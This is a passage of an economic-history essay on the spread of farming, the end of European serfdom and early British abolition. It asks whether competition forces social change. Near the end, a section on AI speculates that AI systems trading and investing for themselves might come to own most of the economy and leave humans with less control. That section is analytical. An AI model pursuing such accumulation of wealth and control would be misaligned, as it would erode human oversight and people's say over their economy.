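Farmers also wait months for their food and depend on a few crops that can all fail in the same year. Bowles estimated the effect of that risk from reconstructed maize harvests in Colorado and from the number of children who survived on Kenyan farms of different sizes. Risk reduced the value of what farmers produced by 8 per cent and the value of what foragers produced by 2 per cent. With risk and delay counted, farming returned 58 or 59 per cent as much as foraging.

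The comparison includes only five foraging populations, and they varied a lot. By one standard test, a gap as large as the original one would occur by chance nearly 8 times in 100, while a test that compares only ranks gives a chance of less than 1 in 200. But most of the known biases make farming look better. The recent farmers had metal tools and crops that people had been improving for thousands of years, and the recent foragers mostly lived on land that farmers didn't want.

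Skeletons partly support Bowles. In most places where archaeologists have compared them, early farmers were shorter than earlier foragers and had more joint disease and more worn teeth. Some of this may reflect infections from living close to each other and to animals, rather than harder work for food. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) also discusses Harris lines, layers of spongy bone that form when a starving child gets enough food to grow again. In seven pairs of populations from before and after the adoption of farming, the number of lines fell markedly in five pairs, stayed about the same in one and rose slightly in one. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and 11 lines each, while early farmers there were about three centimetres shorter but had only four lines.

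Foragers seem to have eaten better than farmers on average but gone hungry more often. A parent who had watched a child starve through a winter might well have preferred the farmer's diet. That weakens Assadi's claim that most people would have rejected farming, at least for the first people to take it up.

### Why anyone started

Matranga thinks settled life was a reasonable response to the climate. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt made northern seasons more extreme, until by 12,000 years ago sunlight varied more between summer and winter than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Moving camp no longer helped when food was short everywhere within reach, so people stored food instead. They then had to stay near their stores, and settled people with a supply of seeds were already close to farming.

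Matranga's model has a hill and a valley. The hill yields 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ is the strength of the seasons. The valley yields nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, where γ is its advantage over the hill that month. Nomads spend each month in whichever place has more food. Settlers stay on the hill, store the summer's extra food and eat one unit each month. The model adds the logarithms of the two months' food, because losing a unit of food hurts more than gaining one helps. Settling is therefore better whenever (1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) is less than 1. If γ is 0.2 and σ is 0.3, the product is 1.3 × 0.9, or 1.17, and a band keeps moving. If σ is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.8 × 0.4, or 0.72, and the band settles, although this cuts its total food from 2.2 units to 2.

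The theory makes four predictions about each place where people invented farming: the seasons became more extreme beforehand, people settled before they farmed, they stored food intensively only after settling, and they stored food before they farmed. Matranga tested these predictions on seven independent origins of farming and confirmed 22 of 28. Only half held in Mexico and eastern North America, and in Mexico some farming came before settlement. Worldwide, places with an 8°C larger temperature difference between summer and winter adopted farming about 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier. However, seven origins are very few for a statistical analysis, and when Matranga compared places only with nearby places, the effect on adoption dates shifted from temperature to rainfall.

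If Matranga is right, people who had never met responded to similar winters in similar ways. That is a form of determinism, but it doesn't depend on competition.

An older explanation is that crowding led people to farm. *Spread of the cycles* (2024) describes a threshold of population density above which extra hours of foraging yield so little that some farming becomes worthwhile. However, burials in the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean coast and its hinterland, show that the population was steady or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there.

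Bowles and Choi argue that so few people invented farming, even though foragers knew that plants grow from seeds, because most foraging groups required anyone who obtained a lot of food at once to share it. Sharing makes sense when the food is a large animal, but it leaves little reason to plant a field. About fifty years ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. The others harvested it and shared it among the whole group, as custom required, and the two men gave up.

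Farmers need neighbours who respect their ownership of crops, and nobody can create that custom alone. As in a stag hunt, each person does best by doing what the others do. A group can therefore remain stuck with foraging and sharing, or with farming and private property, even if neither produces more food than the other. This fits a survey of 870 small-scale societies, in which about 23 per cent got at most 15 per cent of their food from crops and herds, and another 23 per cent got at least 85 per cent. If societies were spread evenly, only 15 per cent would fall in each group.

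The foragers most likely to take up farming were those who had settled at unusually rich sites and already owned houses, stores or fishing gear. At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, foragers seem to have extended ownership from nets to crops and trees. Property alone was not enough, since peoples in California owned boats and used bead money but didn't farm.

In Bowles and Choi's model, a group changes its customs when enough members happen to break the old ones at the same time. That could happen among a dozen households but would take far too long in a village of a hundred families. They suggest that villagers at places such as Abu Hureyra, in Syria, may have discussed and agreed on new rules, much as they must have done to organise their mass gazelle hunts. If so, farming arose partly through social choice, meaning deliberate collective decisions, though only on the scale of a village.

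### Replacement or conversion

Most of the world got farming from other people rather than inventing it. Bowles thinks competition mattered most at this stage, as farming spread. Settled mothers did not have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they could have more children. Grain stores and herds attracted raiders, which gave farmers a reason to arm themselves. Farmers also had the numbers to take land from their neighbours.

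Ancient DNA can help show whether farmers replaced foragers or foragers took up farming themselves, which the archaeological record of weapons could not do. Near the origins of farming, the DNA points to foragers taking it up. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues found in 2016 that the first farmers of the southern Levant and those of the Zagros Mountains in Iran were genetically very different, and that each group descended from local foragers. Crops and methods must have passed between peoples who largely stayed where they were.

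Farming spread through Europe mostly because farmers moved. People of mainly Anatolian descent migrated west, averaging about a kilometre a year and mixing with foragers on the way, and reached Britain about 6,000 years ago. Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) studied the genomes of 6 people who lived in Britain before farming and 67 who lived there after. They found very little ancestry from the earlier population in the later one, except in a few individuals in western Scotland.

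In the eastern Baltic, by contrast, Eppie Jones and colleagues reported in 2017 that foragers took up pottery without any sign of mixing with Anatolian farmers. These foragers kept living mainly from hunting and fishing long after people further south had begun farming.

We cannot tell from genomes whether Britain's foragers died in fights, caught new diseases or were too few to leave much trace. Forager populations could be very sparse. One estimate puts the whole population of Europe at the end of the last ice age at about 29,000, though with a wide margin of error. Farmers could replace a population that sparse without conquest, by keeping up a slightly higher birth rate for centuries. Britain would still be a good example for Assadi's argument, since selection doesn't require violence.

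### Refusals and reversals

People adopted farming slowly. At Ohalo II, in what is now Israel, settled foragers cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago and then apparently stopped, and archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* describes different routes into farming across the Fertile Crescent, the arc of well-watered land from the Levant to the Persian Gulf. Wild cereals can become fully domesticated in fewer than ten human generations, but rice took as long as 5,000 years in China.

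The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), see this slowness as a sign of freedom. They argue that people experimented with crops for thousands of years while avoiding dependence on them, and that some, as in California, knew about farming and rejected it. The historian Walter Scheidel objected in a 2022 review that they give too much weight to ideas and too little to the material conditions that favoured farming and states in the long run.

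Slow domestication is in any case weak evidence that people were reluctant to farm, because the speed of domestication depends on how people harvest. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* (2026) concludes that cutting with sickles was only a minor way foragers there obtained plants, and lists plucking, uprooting and beating seed heads into containers as alternatives. Beating gathers the seeds that drop easily, so it doesn't favour plants that hold on to their seeds, the main trait that separates domesticated cereals from wild ones. People who harvested this way could have sown grain eagerly for centuries without changing it much.

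Australia is a stronger case of people doing without farming. Captain Cook wondered in 1770 why nobody farmed near Cape York, when the islands to the north were full of useful crops. Large parts of the continent suit crops that New Guineans had grown for thousands of years, and Australians borrowed other technology from farmers in the region. Bowles and Choi think Australians lacked the necessary property rights. Matranga points out that the sharp rise in seasonality happened only in the northern hemisphere. Neither account requires Australians to have decided against farming, but they did without it until the late eighteenth century, separated by sea from most of the people who might have displaced them.

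Much of Britain took up growing cereals, a central part of farming, and then gave it up for about 1,800 years. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller (2012) compared radiocarbon dates for cereal grains with dates for wild foods such as hazelnuts. Cereals arrived about 6,000 years ago, became scarce about 5,300 years ago and returned in quantity only about 3,500 years ago. In between, when Stonehenge was built, Britons had not gone back to foraging but lived largely from their herds. Stevens and Fuller link the change to a worsening climate and a falling population. Cereals survived better in parts of Scotland, especially the Northern Isles.

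In 2018, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues found that migrants from continental Europe began arriving in Britain around 4,400 years ago and replaced about 90 per cent of its ancestry within a few centuries. But large-scale cereal growing did not return for most of another thousand years, so it can hardly explain why the newcomers prevailed.

None of this refutes Assadi. Farmers' share of the world's population can keep growing while one island gives up cereals for two millennia, and competition can still force the spread of farming, given enough time and enough places where farmers win. But the pressure was weak, judging by how slowly it harmed people who chose not to farm. In southern Scandinavia, foragers with rich fishing grounds survived without farming for more than a thousand years after farmers had settled to their south.

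### Farmers without rulers

Farming also left open what kind of society farmers would live in. Bowles and Choi give these approximate dates for the first domesticated crops and the first states:

| Region | First crops (years ago) | First state (years ago) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | 11,500 | 5,500 | 6,000 |
| Northern Peru | 10,000 | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| Mexico | 9,000 | 2,400 | 6,600 |
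| China | 8,000 | 4,100 | 3,900 |
| Highland New Guinea | more than 7,000 | none before colonial rule | – |
| Eastern United States | 5,000 | none before colonial rule | – |

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that rulers needed food they could seize in order to build states. They reject the usual explanation, that farming produced a surplus which could feed rulers and soldiers, because better harvests normally lead to more people and leave no surplus. Wheat ripens all at once and has to last the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it off. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest, so it is harder to seize. James Scott notes in *Against the Grain* that there is no record of a state based on cassava.

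Mayshar and colleagues tested this on 1,248 societies, most of which ethnographers described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Rulers might have made their subjects grow grain, so the researchers predicted each society's main crop from how much better its land and climate suited cereals than roots. Cereal growers had more layers of authority above the village than root growers, who had about as few as people who did not farm. More productive land made no difference to the number of layers. For a second test, the researchers used the exchange of crops across the Atlantic after 1492, because it changed which crops did best in most countries. Hierarchy increased with the advantage of cereals over roots, but not with the productivity of the land. Mayshar and colleagues don't regard any one of their tests as proof, and they accept that grain might have led to rulers in other ways, such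 as through shared granaries or trade.

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated when traits such as grain growing, taxation and statehood appeared along its branches. Grain growing most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive farming, with irrigation and fertiliser, was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, written for general readers, they add that societies tended to lose fruit, vegetables and roots as states formed. Some of the samples are small, and a tree of languages is an imperfect guide to how customs spread.

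David Schönholzer and Pieter François dispute the role of crops altogether. According to *The Origins of States*, a blog essay on their work, they find that states appeared faster and more often in rich environments that people could not easily leave.

Whichever account is right, grain did not make rulers unavoidable at any particular time. Farmers in Southwest Asia grew it for 6,000 years before they had a state, and the graves and houses of Abu Hureyra show no sign of a ruling class. Households at Çatalhöyük, in Anatolia, stored their crops privately 9,000 years ago but displayed their hunting trophies in public spaces, where they probably shared the meat. Graeber and Wengrow have better evidence for this variety among early farming societies than for the idea that humanity could have gone on declining to farm.

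The variety narrowed later. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) reports that most people may not have lived under a centralised government until the seventeenth century, after which Eurasian states conquered many of the peoples who still lived without one. Competition between societies apparently favoured states as well as farming, but it took around 5,000 years to bring most people under state rule.

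### Nobody to agree with

Assadi says that foragers could not have prevented the rise of farming because Stone Age technology did not allow a choice on that scale. This seems right. At the end of the ice age there were perhaps 5 million people in tens of thousands of independent groups, most of which had never heard of one another. A ban in the Levant would not have stopped people in China or Mexico from taking up farming.

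The first people to sow barley also had no reason to ban farming, because they could not foresee that their descendants would be shorter or that their harvests would be taxed. By the time these harms were clear, the population had grown too large to feed by foraging, so even a whole region could not give up farming without famine.

Farming is therefore good evidence of what competition can do when people cannot see where they are heading and cannot make binding agreements with their rivals. It is much weaker evidence about governments that know who their rivals are, can negotiate with them and have some idea of the danger. Assadi partly concedes this, noting that people's failure to choose in the past may be a poor guide to the future if they lacked the means to choose. But modern governments may have less time than foragers did. Farming crossed Europe at a kilometre a year, and foragers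 who refused it often had centuries before it reached them.

A single group could stop its own members from farming. Among the Batek, a custom that everyone in the camp followed was enough to stop two men from becoming farmers, but it could not stop the farmers nearby from growing rice.

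## The end of serfdom and the rise of capitalism in Europe

Unlike the first farmers, the lords of medieval Europe had courts, parliaments and armies that could impose a decision on a whole country, and many tried to use these to keep serfdom. A serf held a plot of land from a lord and paid for it with money, produce and labour on the lord's own fields. Ordinary tenants paid for their land too, but a serf also needed the lord's permission to leave and usually had to pay a fee for it. The lord was often the local judge. By one estimate, English lords took about half of what their unfree peasants produced.

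Between 1346 and 1353 the Black Death killed between a third and three-fifths of Europe's people. Workers became scarce and expensive, and there were fewer people to feed. Peters reports in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death* that English wheat cost about half as much in the later fifteenth century as it had before the plague. Lords everywhere wanted help. In 1444, for example, an official in Prussia told the Grand Master of the Teutonic Order, the crusading order that ruled there, that the knights wanted a law barring peasants from leaving without a letter from their lord.

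Serfdom had disappeared from most of western Europe by the early sixteenth century. East of the river Elbe, peasants who had been among the freest in Europe lost the right to move, and in some places lords were still adding to their burdens in the eighteenth century. Labour was scarce in both regions, yet they changed in opposite directions, which suggests that scarcity did not have a fixed effect on how people worked.

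The shock may have varied somewhat by region. Peters lists broadly similar death rates for England, France, Spain and Norway, but has hardly any figures for the lands where serfdom later became harshest. Still, the population of Prussia and Poland fell from the late fourteenth century on, so lords there were also short of workers.

### Ten lords and eighty families

Scarce labour can either free workers or bind them, as a small example shows. Ten lords have ten plots each. A plot yields 10 sacks of grain a year, and a family needs 4 to live. Before the plague, 120 families want the 100 plots, so a lord can charge 6 sacks in rent per plot and replace anyone who refuses. Each lord collects 60 sacks. Paying guards to hold the families by force would take one sack per family and bring in nothing extra, because the families already hand over all they can spare.

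The plague leaves 80 families, eight for each lord. If every lord still charges 6 sacks per family, each collects 48. But a lord who charges 5 can attract two families from the neighbours, fill all ten plots and collect 50. Once the others match that rent, each lord has eight families again and collects 40. A lord can then gain by making another small cut, and rents keep falling because an empty plot earns nothing. Peters describes the lords as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma.

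Now suppose the ruler orders every lord to send runaways back. The lords can charge 6 sacks again, less 1 for guards.

| | Rent per family | Each lord's income | What a family keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| After it, with families free to move | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 | rises towards 10 |
| After it, with lords returning runaways | 6 | 40, after paying guards | 4 |

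Using force wasted the lords' money before the plague, but afterwards all their income came from it. Force would stop being profitable if families could go somewhere the lords didn't control. If a nearby town sheltered runaways, and this raised the cost of holding a family from 1 sack to 6, the lords would gain nothing from holding anyone.

In this example, competition between lords frees the families unless the lords bind them by agreeing not to compete. The effect of scarce labour therefore depended on whether lords could act together, whether the state would help them, and where a runaway could go. Historians disagree about which of these mattered most.

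### Population, trade and towns

The historian Michael Postan thought population explained most of the decline of serfdom. As the population grew in the thirteenth century, peasants competed for land and had to accept heavier labour dues. After the Black Death, lords had to compete for tenants, so they lowered rents and gave up their powers over the peasants. The theory fits England well. Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie found a similar cycle in Languedoc, in southern France, after serfdom had ended. The population grew, families divided their farms into ever smaller plots, harvests failed to keep up, and the population fell again through hunger and disease.

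The American historian Robert Brenner argued against this theory in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976) by comparing regions. In the thirteenth century, lords in England and parts of northern France were demanding more from their serfs. But the peasants around Paris, the most crowded part of France, won their freedom in the same period. Competition for land helped a lord only if he had the right to raise the rent, and free tenants paid a fixed customary sum regardless of demand. After the Black Death, lords in Catalonia tightened their control while lords in England were losing theirs.

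Others, including the economist Paul Sweezy in 1950, argued that long-distance trade undermined serfdom from outside. Lords needed cash to buy the goods that merchants brought, and estates that ran on forced labour looked inefficient compared with production for sale. Serfs could also flee to towns, a refuge they lacked in Eastern Europe, where towns were few and small.

Peasants all along the Seine grew food for the Paris market, yet Brenner points out that some of their districts were free, some half-free and some unfree. Eastern lords tightened serfdom while selling more grain to the West. Brenner also doubts that towns offered much refuge. They rarely held more than a tenth of a region's population, and their guilds did not want competition from newcomers. When peasants in East Prussia revolted in 1525, the leading citizens of Königsberg opposed them, and the other townspeople, who were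 fighting those leaders, sent no help. Catalan peasants won their revolt without significant help from towns.

### The power of lords and peasants

Brenner himself argued that the same scarcity gave each side a reason to fight. Peasants could use it to demand freedom, and lords had to take freedom away to protect their incomes. He thought the result depended on which side was stronger.

In England, lords charged peasants more for permission to leave, and Parliament passed laws to hold down wages. Peasants ran away, rebelled and refused to pay, and by 1400 the lords had failed. In Catalonia, lords made progress until peasants raised armies. The war ended in 1486 with a royal settlement, the Sentence of Guadalupe, that gave peasants their freedom and permanent rights to their farms, including abandoned ones they had taken over since the plague.

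Brenner thought the difference between western and eastern Germany went back to how people had settled the land. Western villagers had shared pastures to manage and had been defending them against lords for centuries. Many villages elected their own mayors, fixed their rents and got these rights in writing. In the East, lords had organised the settlement of new land. The villages were smaller, generally had no common land and tended to belong to one lord, who often controlled the mayor. Western villages often had two or more lords, so peasants could play one off against another. The main exception in the East, the revolt of 1525, fits the theory because it began in Samland, a part of East Prussia where older communities had survived colonisation.

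The article started what *The Brenner debate revisited* (2010) calls one of the defining controversies in economic history, and both Postan and Le Roy Ladurie wrote replies. One difficulty is that power is hard to measure except by seeing who won. Village organisation is a better measure, because historians can observe it before the conflict, but it doesn't always predict the result. Peters notes that Russia and Bohemia had fairly well-organised villages before the Black Death, and that lords won over village leaders with privileges. In Bohemia, villages even reported neighbours who left illegally, because those who stayed had to do the missing workers' share.

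### Free land and the state

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Postan. Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. If land is plentiful and peasants can move, nobody will work for a landowner for less than they could make on their own farm. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, and so had no class of rural landlords. A country with plenty of land can support such a class only if the government keeps workers from leaving, whether they are serfs or slaves.

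Domar's main example was Russia. From the late fifteenth century it fought long wars against its neighbours and could not pay enough soldiers from taxes, so the state gave them land instead. Land was of little use to a soldier without peasants to farm it, so the state gradually stopped peasants from leaving.

Domar admitted that the theory did not explain why serfdom failed to return to western Europe after the Black Death, and he attributed this to politics. Most historians thought the western European case refuted the theory. But countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can hide the effect of scarce labour. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards therefore studied a single country in *Was Domar Right?* (2021), where all villages had similar laws.

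They chose Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, where a 1757 tax survey recorded how much land each village had and how much work it owed its lord. The survey has usable data on 11,336 villages, 84 per cent of which owed forced labour. The average village had 13 households, which together owed 27 days of work a week. Many serfs also had to bring oxen or horses, so the researchers made a second measure that included the animals' work.

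Villages with more land might have owed more labour for some unrelated reason. To reduce this problem, Klein and colleagues matched 5,199 of the villages to a 1654 survey and used land per farm from that survey to predict land per household in 1757. Serfs could not easily move to villages with more land in the meantime, because they needed permission to leave. The estimate would still be biased if something before 1654 had affected both the amount of land and the labour dues.

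They found that Domar was right about Bohemia. Where households had 10 per cent more land, villages owed up to 4 per cent more human labour. When labour with animals was included, the increase was more than 5 per cent in nearly all villages. The effect weakened as land became more plentiful and vanished in the few villages that had the most. Nearby towns made little difference, and larger towns outside a lord's estate were associated with slightly more forced labour, perhaps because they gave lords somewhere to sell their goods.

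Villages in settlements divided between several lords owed less. The gap was almost 11 days a week in the simplest comparison, but less than 3 after the researchers allowed for village size and nearby towns. This is consistent with lords finding it harder to act together when they shared a settlement, although Klein and colleagues did not set out to test that.

Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, tested the theory on Estonia, where plague struck in the early 1600s, in 1657 and in 1710–12. The last outbreak killed more than half the population, but one estate might lose most of its people while the next lost few, and none of the many local conditions Raster checked predicted which estates lost more. After each outbreak, estates that had lost more of their people demanded more labour for the same amount of land. By 1732, estates demanded an average of about 27 days of labour a week for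 every 6 hectares. A typical household farmed a quarter to a half of that area, so its workers together owed 7 to 14 days a week.

Estonian serfs had few ways to escape, because their mostly German lords controlled access to the towns and helped each other recover runaways. The two studies show that scarce labour made serfdom harsher where the law already favoured lords, but they can't explain why the law favoured lords in Bohemia and stopped favouring them in England. Klein and Ogilvie wrote in a 2018 summary of their work that economic fundamentals "prove paramount". The 2021 paper is more cautious and allows that politics may be the main reason countries differed.

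According to Peters, rulers' policies on serfdom depended on how they paid for war. Rulers had reasons to dislike serfdom, since it slowed growth and handed much of their authority to the nobles. But war was becoming more expensive, and kings who depended on the nobles for money gave them what they asked for. Those who could borrow from rich towns, or draw on colonies or the Church, could refuse. Of the 92 laws on serfdom passed in Europe in the period Peters studied, all but 8 date from between 1500 and 1800, when there was a war somewhere in Europe in most years.

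If Peters is right, towns mattered more as a source of money than as a refuge, and military competition, which is supposed to reward efficient societies, helped to spread an inefficient way of farming. Rulers facing invasion needed money immediately, even if the way they raised it would make the country poorer a century later.

### Tenants who had to compete

The end of serfdom did not automatically lead to capitalism, in which farmers rent land at market rates, hire workers for wages and produce for sale. French peasants also became free, but France mostly kept its small family farms. By the late seventeenth century, English landlords controlled 70 to 75 per cent of England's farmland, while French peasants still held 45 to 50 per cent of France's.

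Competition is an important part of Brenner's explanation. A French peasant with secure rights to a farm had to feed a family and pay taxes and fixed dues, but a more efficient neighbour could not take the land away. An English tenant with a lease had to pay as much rent as anyone else would offer, or lose the farm when the lease ran out. To afford that rent, tenants had to adopt whatever raised output, such as convertible husbandry (alternating fields between crops and grass). Landlords could gain from these improvements too, so they often shared the investment and left the tenant part of the profit.

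By the end of the seventeenth century, England's population was back near its medieval peak, but this time there was no great famine. About 40 per cent of the English no longer worked in farming, and many of them had moved into industry. This is good evidence that competitive pressure can transform an economy.

But the pressure came from particular property rights that people had fought over. After the Black Death, English lords added many abandoned farms to their own land. They also claimed the right to charge whatever they liked when a farm passed to an heir, and used it to push tenants out. Peasants rebelled over this in the 1530s and again in 1549, and lost. In France the crown protected peasants' hereditary rights, partly because it wanted to tax the peasants itself.

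Landlords knew of better farming methods long before most of them felt any need to use them. Battle Abbey, in Sussex, first tried to force free tenants on its manor of Marley into serfdom so that it could charge them more. When that failed, it bought them out and improved the land instead. In the early fourteenth century it was farming the manor with hired labour and convertible husbandry, which alternates land between crops and pasture. Other English lords could still demand more from their serfs, and they rarely followed the abbey's example.

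Brenner may have exaggerated how much the improvement depended on large farms and the threat of eviction. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) that smaller family farmers, many of them with secure rights to their land, had greatly raised English yields before the big estates took over. If so, the chance to profit from a growing market caused some of the improvement that Brenner attributes to the fear of losing a farm.

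### Defeat and emancipation

Military competition eventually helped end serfdom in Prussia. In October 1806, Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt, and the peace that followed cost Prussia about half its territory. A year later the king issued an edict abolishing serfdom. His reforming ministers wanted subjects with a reason to work hard and defend the state. The crown had already begun to free peasants on its own estates, and defeat weakened the nobles who had resisted abolition.

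France had forced Prussia to reform but had not decided who would own the farms, and the nobles still had a great deal of say over the terms. Under later laws, many peasants had to give up a third or a half of their land to end their remaining dues.

In Russia the shock was the Crimean War of 1853–56, which it lost on its own soil to Britain, France and their allies. Serfdom was part of its military problem. Serfs who became soldiers were freed from serfdom, so the state could not train large numbers of men for a few years and send them back to their lords. It had to keep a huge standing army instead of calling up reserves. Dmitry Milyutin, a general who later became minister of war, made this case against serfdom in 1856. Fear of revolt also mattered. That same year Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish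 itself from below. The emancipation of 1861 freed more than 20 million people but made most of them pay for their land over decades.

Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018) measured the economic effects of emancipation by comparing Russian provinces that had many serfs with provinces that had few, before and after 1861. Emancipation raised farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition, and the provinces with many serfs partly caught up. Farm productivity would have risen more if the reform had given land to individual families instead of village communes. Buggle and Nafziger (2018) found in *The slow road from serfdom* that places where serfdom had been more common are still poorer today.

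Serfdom was therefore a handicap and eventually harmed the states that kept it, but this took a very long time. Russia defeated Napoleon with an army of conscripted serfs in 1812, became one of the strongest powers in Europe and kept serfdom for another half-century. A ruler who gave in to the nobles in 1650 would have been dead for generations before the country lost a war because of serfdom. Competition between states may well have made the end of serfdom likely in the long run, but for several centuries the outcome depended on other things.

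Abolition did not always require a military defeat. The German landowners of Estonia and neighbouring Livonia voted to end serfdom in 1816 and 1819, just after Russia's victory over Napoleon. Enlightenment ideas had reached some of them, and there had been revolts. The landowners also gave up little. Estonians could now move and own land, but landowners kept the right to demand labour as rent until the middle of the century, and evicted many peasants. Raster notes that living standards generally fell in the decades after abolition. Those who moved tended to choose estates that demanded less labour, on average about two days a week less for every 6 hectares. Landowners now had to compete for workers, though most workers had no land and little money.

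### From scarce labour to AI

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an essay for Lawfare, Nagar and Eaves (2026) follow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in treating the Black Death as a critical juncture, a shock that turns small differences between institutions into large ones. They expect AI to be another because it will affect many kinds of work, it is developing faster than the law, governments disagree about what it is, and access to it is very unequal. More than 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power is in the United States and China. They predict that countries' institutions will diverge most if AI advances quickly and stays in few hands.

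The comparison supports their main point, that one shock can have opposite results in different countries. But they write that eastern lords used their power to hold down pay "while Western lords did not". English lords did try, with Parliament's help, and failed because peasants resisted and lords kept hiring each other's runaways. That resistance worked in large part because lords needed the peasants, which matters for anyone applying the lesson to AI.

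AI could remove that need. Suppose the ten lords in the earlier example can buy a machine that farms a plot for 2 sacks a year. A lord then keeps 8 sacks from each plot. To compete, a family would have to pay 8 sacks in rent and live on 2, when it needs 4. Machines could farm the empty plots, so it would not matter that the plague had left only 80 families. A serf brings in only 5 sacks after the cost of guards, so the lords would not want serfs either, and would want the families to leave.

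A better precedent than the Black Death might therefore be thirteenth-century England, which had more workers than land for them, or Estonia after 1816, when landowners found they could do without many of their tenants. The example assumes that machines are cheap and can do everything a family does. If important tasks still need people, those who can do them may become scarcer and better paid as AI makes the rest of the work cheaper. How much bargaining power workers keep will depend on how many such tasks remain and how many people can do them.

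Workers can also have power without being scarce. The peasants around Paris won their freedom when land was short and labour plentiful, because they resisted together and the king's court took up their case. But the French crown had reason to protect peasants because it depended on their taxes. A government that drew most of its revenue from machines would have less reason to care whether its people prospered, unless they could vote it out.

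Europe's aristocrats entered the industrial revolution owning most of the wealth and running most of the governments, but within a century or two they had lost their dominance. The new fortunes came from factories, mines and railways, and went largely to people who understood those businesses better than landowners did. Some people hope that if AI does nearly all the work, humans can live comfortably as its owners, much as aristocrats lived on rent, but human owners could lose their dominance in the same way. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share of the economy in each round of investment, their share falls to half its original size after 69 rounds. If they lose 10 per cent, it falls below a tenth after 22. Faster growth would bring the rounds closer together. By this reasoning, AI systems that could trade and invest for themselves might legally end up with most of the economy.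 Humans could still get richer while this happened, as many landowners did, but they would have less and less control.

The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out how owners can stop the leak. Estonia's German landowners were never more than a few per cent of the population, yet they kept their position for some 700 years under Danish, Swedish and Russian rule. For much of that time, the law barred Estonians from owning land. The newly independent Estonian state took most of the Germans' estates in 1919. Elsewhere too, taxes, land reform and wider voting rights helped bring aristocrats down, along with the rise of industry.

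So whether AI systems could build up their own wealth would depend partly on whether the law let them own property and make contracts, and on whether anyone could enforce a ban on this. A country that enforced such a ban might grow more slowly than one that did not, as serf economies did. Russian nobles kept their privileges for two centuries despite slower growth, but a much faster-growing rival would leave a country far less time to respond.

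## The abolition of British slavery

Prussia and Russia abolished serfdom after losing wars, but Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when it had the strongest navy in the world and its merchants led the trade. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Britain's Caribbean colonies then grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar with slave labour. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the nearly 800,000 people whom British colonists still held as slaves.

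If slavery was still profitable when Britain abolished it, then a great power knowingly accepted a loss that could benefit its rivals. If slavery was no longer profitable, Britain was merely dropping a failing industry, and abolition would be another change that competition forced.

### Had slavery stopped paying?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which the historian David Brion Davis summarised in The New York Review of Books in 1988. Williams thought profits from slavery had paid for much of Britain's industrial revolution, but that the sugar colonies went into permanent decline after the United States won its independence. In his account, their soil was worn out and their planters were in debt. They survived because Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily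 than theirs, which led them to grow more than the British market could absorb. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", Williams wrote, and he explained emancipation in 1833 the same way.

This explanation makes two claims, that the colonies had become unprofitable and that British industry no longer needed them. Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, disputed the first, using the same kind of trade statistics Williams had used. The value of trade between Britain and the West Indies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, the period in which Parliament abolished the slave trade, and its long decline began well after the supply of new captives had stopped. Britain had also just conquered fertile, half-empty land in Trinidad and Guiana. Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought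 Britain had killed a healthy part of its own economy.

Most specialists accepted this, but not all. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Selwyn Carrington and David Beck Ryden as historians who still defend the idea of decline. Ryden notes in *Does Decline Make Sense?* that established planters had lobbied against adding more sugar islands to the empire as early as the 1760s, because planters on fresh soil would undercut them. Trade figures also measure the value of goods rather than profit, so a glut could ruin planters while trade stayed high. Such a glut occurred around 1807, when Napoleon was closing European ports to British goods, and it may have weakened the planters at a bad moment for them. But a wartime glut is not permanent decline, and it does not explain why other people had been trying to end the slave trade for twenty years.

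The economic historian Gavin Wright defends the claim about industry in *Slavery and Anglo-American capitalism revisited* (2020). He argues that slavery was vital to the growth of British trade and manufacturing in the eighteenth century. The slave economies bought most of the cotton goods that Britain exported. After 1815, shipping became cheaper and safer, and manufacturers found customers all over the world, not only in the colonies. Slavery still made slave owners rich, but it no longer seemed essential to anyone else.

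Cotton is the obvious difficulty, since British mills depended on slave-grown American cotton until the 1860s. Wright replies that the mills needed cheap cotton, which free farmers could also grow, and that by the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to what it was before the American Civil War. Drescher cites figures from Joseph Inikori that are harder to answer, in which the slave-based Atlantic economies remained the most dynamic part of English overseas trade until 1850.

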